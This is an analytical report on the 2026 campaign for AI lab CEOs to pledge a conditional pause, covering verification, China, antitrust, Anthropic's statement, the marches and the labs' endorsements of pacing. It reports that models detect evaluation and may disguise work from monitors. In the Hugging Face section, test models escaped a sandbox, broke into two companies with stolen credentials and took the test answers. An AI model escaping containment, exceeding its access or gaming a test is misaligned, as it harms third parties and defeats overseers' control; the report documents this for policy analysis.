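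The limit would still slow the lab down. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, and a lab needs large runs to find out which ones. But Scher argues that a lasting halt must also restrict research, which means monitoring people as well as machines. Tens of thousands of people may have the relevant skills. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. A voluntary pledge, without criminal law behind it, would presumably achieve less.

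Safety research would have to continue, or there would be little point in pausing. But safety teams train models too, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Someone would have to decide which borderline projects count as safety research, and the March demand doesn't assign that job to anyone.

It also doesn't give anyone the job of ending the pause. Finke looked at how earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment ended, and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly covered what happens when one country wants to leave. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development. The CEOs could copy this without agreeing in advance on what would make AI safe enough.

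### What inspectors could see from outside

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to check that developers are using their declared chips as they say they are, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

The first step is to count the chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and only a handful of companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it more reliable to track chips from the factory than to search for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They could start at once if the owners let them in. Newer chips could also be located by timing their responses to servers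 around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far away a chip is. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the responses.

Next, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. The pledge leaves existing models in use, so the data centres would stay on, and inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for users). Meters can record power use, and heat and network traffic also give clues. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be enough against a state trying to disguise its work.

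Readings like these are more useful for checking the operator's accounts. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator's records account for only 35 million, the missing million equal about 1,400 chips running all month, and the inspectors should ask what those chips were doing. To test the records, inspectors could re-run a random sample of the jobs and compare the results. That requires a computer that both sides trust, because the jobs contain trade secrets. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines special monitoring hardware in each data centre with a separate, mutually verified data centre for such checks.

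Another method makes large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip answering a user's question sends out only a little text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128, for example, but give each group only a slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The slow connections would also make it harder for several sites to train one model together. Without them, sites with about 5,000 chips each could share a large run, which is a serious loophole.

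But an AI system working as a researcher is running inference. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), from the verification hardware company Amodo, gives as an example of a checkable claim that certain chips are "only being used for inference and not training". A lab could prove this and still have its models designing their successors on those chips. To rule that out, someone would have to examine what the models were writing. Scher suggests using automatic classifiers, though users or the models might disguise the work.

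Chips can also keep protected records of what they run. Nvidia's H100 already has such a feature, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the feature better suited to checking single chips than to proving what happened in a whole frontier training run.

### What people inside a lab could add

Scher proposes placing full-time auditors inside the labs, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Unlike instruments, auditors could read research plans and question staff. They could also look at training code and experiment logs, and ask why a team had booked several thousand chips for a project the auditors didn't know about. To better protect trade secrets, AI systems could screen the code first and show the auditors only what looked suspicious. Amodei thinks the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable is to embed outside evaluators in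 labs, with ongoing access like that of employees.

Employees are the other source of information. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A lab could also have at least five people from different divisions regularly certify that no forbidden work was under way. This takes little effort but wouldn't stop anyone determined to cheat.

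Such methods might well be enough among the American labs. A frontier training run needs a lot of staff, and staff can talk to reporters or take a job with a rival. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible without new technology, because the threat of legal action would deter cheating. That assumes someone has the power to take legal action, and a CEO breaking a public promise would not by itself give anyone that power.

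### What would remain hidden

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Intelligence agencies can look for them with satellites, informants and intercepted messages, but AI research leaves fewer traces than a nuclear weapons programme. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

A pause would also become much harder to verify once AI systems can do the research. While people still do most of it, a secret project needs experts, who are scarce and may reveal the project. With automated research, it would need only chips and a copy of a good enough model.

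Inspectors might instead test a paused lab's models every few months to see whether they had improved. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a lab with a secret model would not hand it over. An unexplained improvement would be a reason to investigate, but finding none would be weak evidence that the lab had paused.

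Good inspections could give a CEO fair confidence that no rival was doing an enormous training run. They would be much less able to detect research into making a rival's next run far more effective. Secret research is also very tempting, and inspections have to be more reliable when the temptation to cheat is stronger.

### How ready the methods are

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research and development, but they thought engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, in under two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* is a little more hopeful. It concludes that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found plausible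 solutions to every difficulty they identified. They thought whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get round the hardware until it had improved substantially.

Barely 50 people worldwide are working on it, according to IFP, and that is an optimistic count. In 2026, Amodo was building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, had a government-funded team trying to defeat the monitoring on its test servers. Both companies stand to gain if the field succeeds, though Lucid's project plans to publish its failures.

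Development costs are modest by the industry's standards. IFP estimates that a cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. It also cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a full version. These figures cover developing and demonstrating the technology. Monitoring the world's AI chips would cost far more.

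A complete halt is in one respect easier to verify than a slowdown, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without knowing anything about AI. IFP warned that without better technology for checking precise limits, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". However, the marchers want existing models to stay in use, which removes most of a complete halt's advantage.

The checks would also have to become stricter the longer the pause lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both pause but keep acquiring chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it started after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more chips. As the pause continues, the leader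 has less time to discover cheating and respond, so it must spend more on monitoring.

In Gan's example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. If it cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. The figures are illustrative and depend on assumptions about how much each country values winning. But they suggest that a pause should come with either a limit on buying chips, which the organisers did not request, or a planned end date.

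### China

Stop the AI Race named the heads of four Western labs but no Chinese executives on its event pages, so it has no Chinese lab's answer to compare with theirs. Finke cites the 2023 statement on extinction risk as evidence that the two countries might cooperate. Hassabis, Amodei and leading AI figures from China signed it. The statement shows some agreement about the danger, but it did not commit its signers to stop.

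Finke estimates that China is around seven months behind the United States in AI, and IFP estimates about eight. IFP expected that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released earlier that year.

The US lead over China depends partly on chips. IFP estimated that export controls had given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power, but only a tenfold advantage in the computing power each country could use. It attributed the difference to four gaps in the controls. The US government had approved some sales of powerful chips to China, and smugglers brought in others. Chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC could make chips for front companies in third countries. And Chinese labs could legally rent American chips abroad. The White House asserts that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, then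 the best Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in Thailand. IFP thought that in the best case, stricter policies could extend the lead to more than two years.

Such a lead would give American labs room to slow down, as Amodei said in Davos, but it would not meet the marchers' condition. The controls both help and hinder verification. If fewer countries have large numbers of chips, inspectors have fewer governments to deal with, but owners of smuggled chips are the least likely to declare them. The controls might also be useful in negotiations. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how foreign buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

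On a strict reading, the pledge has no force unless Chinese labs also pause, because Anthropic and OpenAI may train as long as DeepSeek does. Excluding Chinese labs from the condition would make the pledge stronger but riskier. In Gan's example, the follower would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped alone, and after that a country that had accepted no limits would be ahead.

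The counterargument is that Western pledges would make a Chinese one more likely. Currently, a Chinese official who proposed a joint pause would have no reason to think American companies would accept it. If all their CEOs had publicly promised to stop when China's labs did, the official could at least tell colleagues what China would get in return. Finke expects countries inside an agreement to press others to join, since the danger affects everyone. IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to develop guidelines and prepare for verification. The companies' pledges would give them something concrete to discuss.

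Pausing first for a limited period might also be less dangerous than it sounds. In Gan's example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's published work and products. This help shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month gap. A three-month Western pause, with a public invitation to China to join, would therefore use up only part of the lead. This goes beyond the pledge, though, and none of the CEOs has offered it.

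Companies can't negotiate with the Chinese government or inspect its data centres, so US officials would also have to want an agreement.

### Whether rivals may agree to stop

Competition law exists largely to prevent companies from agreeing to compete less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might never consider the reasons for it.

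Safety may not be a good defence even if a court considers it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

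Each CEO's promise would depend on what the others did, rather like an offer awaiting acceptance, so separate promises may not be as much safer than a contract as they look. The details that would make the pledge work, such as a list of labs, a start date, inspections and penalties, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement. The vague March wording is the safest version legally, but it is also the least likely to stop anyone's training.

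On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement six days earlier, when their leaders publicly supported a slower pace of development. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If a court accepted that argument, it would apply more strongly to four CEOs who made the pledge, since a pause holds back more than a slowdown does. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

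Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for one before starting work. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An earlier Lawfare article had suggested copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

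The idea of an antitrust exemption has met a lot of resistance. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to shield their businesses from new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.

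The critics have a point about the pledge. A pause that covers every lab must also cover new ones, or a start-up could overtake everyone. But the companies, like a cartel, would have an interest in keeping out new competitors whether or not they cared about safety.

Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at certain danger thresholds would largely solve the problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), competition experts mostly opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the government. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described to it. To request one, the labs would first have to write a plan for the pause, which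 could include named participants, a start date and an independent auditor.

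## June and July 2026: Anthropic's conditional statement and the second march

On 4 June 2026, about eleven weeks after the San Francisco rally, Anthropic published a sentence that resembles the pledge. It appears near the end of *When AI builds itself*, a long post by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark for the company's in-house Anthropic Institute. Most of the post presents figures on how much of the work of building Claude the company had already handed to Claude, and Anthropic bases its argument for being able to pause on them.

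### How much of the work Claude was doing

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the real gain, since counting lines of code does not measure their quality. In March it had polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

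Claude was also getting better at running experiments. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in safety research, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 worth of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

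The evidence that Claude could decide what to work on is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. The judge, another copy of Claude that could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64% of cases and the researcher's choice in the rest. Anthropic's best model from the previous November scored 51%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

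None of this shows how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Suppose that writing code takes up half of a research project, and Claude does that half eight times as fast. The whole project then takes about 56% as long as before, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic already had this problem, because its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. The company said it had not reached recursive self-improvement and might never reach it, but that this could happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

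### "We expect that we would"

Anthropic thought slowing down would probably be good for the world if it were possible, but that doing so could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. The institute would therefore help build systems that let labs check whether the others had really slowed or stopped. If such systems existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

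Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The statement has the same if-then form as the pledge, but almost every clause is different.

| | The pledge (March wording) | Anthropic's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Each CEO | The company, in a post by a co-founder and a colleague |
| How firmly | "publicly commit" | "we expect" |
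| To do what | Pause | Slow down or temporarily pause |
| If who else does it | Every other lab | Other developers "at or near the frontier" |
| With what proof | None mentioned | The others must act "in a verifiable manner" |
| What has to exist first | Nothing | Systems for verifying a slowdown or pause |

The biggest practical difference is the requirement that verification systems exist first. Under the March wording, a lab would have to stop as soon as the others did. Anthropic's sentence has no effect until somebody builds the systems, and the harder parts were probably years away. Anthropic promised research, and conversations with policymakers and other companies in the coming months, but set no date for having anything ready. As one of the builders, it would also have some influence over when its condition was met. The requirement is reasonable, but a lab that never wanted to stop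 could repeat the same sentence for years.

The phrase "slow down or temporarily pause" also leaves Anthropic a choice. Anthropic presumably meant that it would do whatever the others did, but read literally, the sentence would allow it to respond to a complete halt by its rivals by training slightly more slowly.

Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. This required fewer other labs to stop than the marchers' pledge did. Under the plain March wording, a small developer far behind the leaders could block the pledge, but it could not block Anthropic's condition. Anthropic added that the terms would have to cover what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The organisers had left these sensible questions open, and Anthropic did not answer them either.

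Trazzi objected to the word "expect". He wrote on the campaign's website that a CEO's expectation is not a commitment, and that the campaign needs commitments. He is right that the two differ. If Anthropic's conditions were all met and it kept training, it could say that it had wrongly predicted its own behavior, rather than broken a promise.

But a public promise by Amodei would not have been legally binding either, and would have differed from saying "expect" mainly in how embarrassing it would be to back out later. Just that February, Anthropic had dropped a written commitment to pause, so "expect" may have been the more honest word.

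Gizmodo called the sentence "what feels like a halfhearted commitment" and suspected that Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public, was thinking of its future shareholders. Other readers greatly overstated it. The headline of Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), continued "and urges a global pause on development". The following week, the campaign group ControlAI published a rebuttal, *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, which correctly pointed out that Anthropic had only said it would be good to have the *option* of pausing. ControlAI also called the vagueness deliberate, which is harder to establish, and said that a post OpenAI had just published did not call for a pause either.

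### The march of 11 July

Stop The AI Race first planned its second march for 27 June, then moved it to 11 July. It had provisionally listed the same route as in March, but the marchers started outside OpenAI in Mission Bay and walked to Anthropic and then Google DeepMind, with speeches planned at all three.

Hassabis, whom the organisers had left off the route in March, now replaced Musk alongside Amodei and Altman. Leaving out Musk was odd, because even if the other three CEOs had all made the pledge that afternoon, none would have had to pause until Musk's company, xAI, did.

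By July the organisers had also tightened the demand. Sloan quotes it as requiring the CEO of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier model development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same".

The word "credibly" brings the demand closer to Anthropic's "verifiable", but the standard seems lower. If a lab cancelled its chip orders, let reporters talk to its staff and moved its training teams to other work, most people would find its pause credible. Anthropic, by contrast, was asking for systems that didn't exist yet. The organisers did not say who would decide whether a pause was credible, so presumably each CEO would, and a CEO who wanted to keep going could always find a reason to doubt the others. One supporter, writing online before the march, preferred to read the demand as a promise to stop once every major lab had *made the same promise*.

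Sloan quoted Anthropic's June passage and thought the spirit of the marchers' demand "shines clearly through" it, despite "a few extra clauses". This is generous to Anthropic, because the disagreement is mostly about those clauses. Still, Anthropic had given the campaigners no text to argue about in March, and by July the two sides were arguing over whether Anthropic should commit to pausing or only say it expected to, whether slowing down was enough, and whether the promise had to wait for new technology.

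Four days before the march, Trazzi expected around 200 people. Sloan put the crowd in the "low hundreds", and the highest figure reported was about 400. The march was probably larger than the one in March, when Trazzi counted nearly 200 people, and may have been twice the size. Police escorted the marchers, and a marching band played.

Thirteen groups took part, under the name The AI Protest. One writer who encouraged readers to go said about half the crowd would be people worried about AI catastrophe and the other half would come from groups such as opponents of data centres. Another supporter mentioned nurses, artists and climate campaigners, and also wanted lab employees to come, because they could say that they were building these systems and were still asking for a slowdown. The supporter suggested that employees who feared being recognised agree to go only if enough colleagues went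 too, say ten, which is a conditional commitment like the pledge but with a much clearer trigger.

A coalition like this doesn't fit the demand very well. Someone who objects to a data centre's water use gains little from a promise that Amodei would stop training if DeepSeek did. The coalition makes more sense given what Trazzi said about the campaign's purpose, which had shifted from convincing CEOs towards making AI matter more to voters and politicians. For that purpose, the number of people and the range of groups matter more than whether each marcher cares about the demand's wording. A few hundred people is still a small number in politics. Sloan, who passed the baseball stadium during a Giants game, may be right that the great majority of the fans inside would agree with the marchers more than with the AI companies, but those fans had not joined the march.

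The narrow demand was still useful because it had brought Sloan there and gave the marchers something to measure the CEOs' next statements against. Three days later, on 14 July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body that would review frontier AI models before launch, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The proposal resembles the "minimum standards" he had mentioned in Davos, and both would let development continue.

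### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. It had been testing how well two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's staff had confined both to a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from other systems.

The models found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and got the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion by itself. It reported the break-in to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,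 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

The models' only goal was a higher score, but they achieved it by doing something nobody had asked for, and their developer took days to find out. This is a mild case of what people in this debate mean by loss of control.

Axios reported that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. So a leading lab stopped, temporarily and to some extent, without waiting for the others. Nolan also reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to halt development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which it had never meant to release.

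By the beginning of August, Anthropic had disclosed that its models, too, had broken into outside systems during security tests. The break-ins made a slowdown look more urgent. But it also looked harder to arrange, because the Chinese lab Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which Axios described as having reached frontier-level performance, with weights that anyone could download.

### The employees' letter

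On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time". They said nobody yet has the technical tools or the institutions to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Their one request was that the US support an international effort to build such tools, and it applied specifically to "the frontier of automated AI development".

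The signatories made no promises on behalf of their labs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

There were 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison reported the total. Amodei, Clark and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Notebookcheck also lists Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI chief scientist who now runs the start-up SSI. Of the three CEOs the marchers had questioned that month, only Amodei was among the prominent signatories.

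By signing, he didn't answer their question, since the letter is about what the government should do. But his signature is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in June, that it expected to slow down or pause once verification systems existed. He was asking Washington to help create those systems. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its June research as pointing to the need for such tools, in a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

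OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and Altman said the company had helped shape its language. On Capitol Hill on 29 July, he said he thought pacing was "in everyone's interest". He also told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to "harden" against what the new models could do. This was a considerable change for someone Axios called a leading proponent of acceleration. But his statements were vaguer than the pledge, because he spoke of pacing rather than pausing, said only that pacing "may" be necessary, and did not say what OpenAI would do if its rivals stopped.

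Meta was openly divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, its CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", The Next Web reported. The marchers had not put their question to Zuckerberg, but if Meta counts as a major lab, he could keep the pledge from taking effect. In July he sounded less likely than Altman or Amodei to make the pledge.

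The signatories were also appealing to the Trump administration, which had held up several models in the previous two months under few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials were evidently willing to make a lab wait, but they had restricted access to finished models, while the letter was about the research that produces the next ones.

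### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a short reply to the letter. "It is their company," he wrote. "They could just stop."

Most of the signatories don't run a lab and could at most resign, so the objection applies more fairly to Amodei. The signatories cited the familiar problem of competitive pressure. In a more strongly worded comment published with the letter, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compared the prospect of AI improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so the labs had to coordinate to survive. Anthropic had given a slightly different reason in June. It wrote that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would change only who was in front and would not start the wider deliberation that the world lacks.

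These answers explain why a lab would rather not stop alone, but they don't show that it can't. OpenAI had just stopped some of its training for its own reasons. Competition law doesn't prevent a lab from stopping alone either, since it applies to agreements, and Lawfare noted that a lab pausing by itself makes no agreement. The signatories were in effect judging that pausing alone would require a large sacrifice and achieve little, which is a respectable argument and may well be right.

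It also leaves out something the CEOs could have done much more easily that week: say publicly that they would stop if the others did. One signatory, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came close to this point. He wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that he had signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, meaning that everyone would know that everyone else knew it too. He also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved, and a conditional pledge would be an obvious first draft.

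Christian Catalini, an economist, asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" This criticism partly misses what the letter proposed. The signatories had asked for an international effort, not for American labs to go first, and had said that countries, like companies, are under pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan reports that some experts have in mind something like nuclear arms control, in which both sides accept limits and inspect each other. Christian Ryan, a signatory at Anthropic who is not American, thought an effort backed by the United States was vital for the free world's liberty and for everyone's prosperity.

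Catalini's question is harder to answer if it is about what will happen next. The signatories did not explain why the Chinese government would agree to limits just as its companies were catching up. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. That is a good reason both to want an agreement and to expect that one will be hard to get. It was also unclear whether the US government would agree, since the Trump administration had argued that international rules on AI would handicap America against China. The marchers' wording avoids Catalini's objection because it does not require any American lab to stop before the Chinese labs do.

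The Next Web also mentions the suspicion that the big labs wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out, and calls it "a charge, not a proven motive". The presence of Schulman and Sutskever, who work at much younger companies, is weak evidence against that suspicion.

### Did the protests have anything to do with it?

Trazzi partly credited the March protest for what Anthropic and OpenAI said afterwards. The case is strongest for Anthropic's June sentence, which came less than three months after protesters marched to the company's front door. It also takes the form they had asked for, something like a promise to stop if others do.

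But Anthropic could have thought of that without a march. In January, Amodei had talked in Davos about slowing down if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race, and in February the company had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to include promises that depended on its competitors. Anthropic justified the June post with data about Claude. The protest may have affected the wording, or persuaded someone at Anthropic that the company needed to say something about pausing, but nobody outside the company has published evidence of either.

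The July letter is easier to explain without the protests. Fortune (2026) reported that the wave of incidents with rogue AI agents prompted it. Axios traced the change of mood to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had learned to find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, followed by the June post and the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios also mentioned that calls for a slowdown had once come mainly from sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres. Campaigners therefore called for a slowdown before the labs' employees did, but the employees could have reached the same view from what they saw at work.

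The break-in is probably only part of the explanation. OpenAI disclosed it just seven days before the letter came out, and in that time the two non-profits that organised the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, would have had to draft it, discuss the language with OpenAI and collect more than a thousand signatures. It seems likelier that they had already begun, and that the incident made people readier to sign.

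The available evidence also suggests that the petition originated in the labs themselves. After OpenAI fired them from its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the petition then popularised. They count 394 OpenAI employees among the petition's signatories. If the idea had come from the marches, the petition would probably have used the word "pause", as Trazzi had for months, but the signatories were making a different request and chose a different word.

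Krueger, who had spoken at the March rally, did not claim credit. He told Nolan that many signatories were probably motivated by "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to", which could include protests. Several signatories who publicly explained their reasons cited how fast the models were improving. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and was still shocked by the recent pace.

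The best sign that the protesters had any influence is a comment by Stephanie Chan, another Google researcher. Explaining why she signed, she wrote that many prominent AI leaders had publicly supported the ability to slow down, and gave Hassabis as an example. She may have been thinking of his answer in Davos, and Emily Chang may have asked him about a pause because of the hunger strike outside his office. Both links are guesses. If both are right, the protesters helped produce a statement that a signatory later found useful, but this would account for only one reason given by one of more than a thousand people.

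## September to December 2026: the lab leaders endorse a slower pace

Two of the labs had stopped some of their training before any CEO asked the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI did so in July, after its models broke into Hugging Face. On 2 September Nolan (2026) reported, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic had stopped some too. Ten days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress everywhere, and by that evening Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all publicly agreed. Campaigners had been questioning these four leaders for a year, but none of the four promised that day to pause if the others did.

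### Nine hours on 12 September

According to Berkowitz, Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right", although his company had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

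These men rarely agree, so their endorsements were news, but the endorsements were weak as promises. Musk's was three words long, and he had signed the 2023 open letter the same year he founded xAI. Altman's "we" could mean OpenAI, the industry or everybody. Hassabis had given up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind the month before, so it was unclear whether he could slow down a training run there.

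Altman did announce one concrete decision. In an interview released the same day, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Private companies can more easily disappoint their investors temporarily. The decision postponed raising a great deal of money, but it did not limit what OpenAI could train.

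With the midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the lab leaders' support for a slower pace a rare moment of agreement but thought other forces were still pushing the labs to speed up.

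### What Amodei proposed

Amodei changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had also frightened him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

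His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's.
- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need government support for some of this, because of competition law.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that those governments comply.

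Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. It left limits on speed for the labs and governments to work out together, so another lab could have made the same commitment that weekend without slowing down.

Amodei repeated that pacing did not mean halting. But part of his argument supports a pause at least as well as it supports a slower pace. He wrote that stopping or slowing made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Those models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and he compared studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The current models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, safety researchers would have plenty to study for a long time after the labs stopped building new ones.

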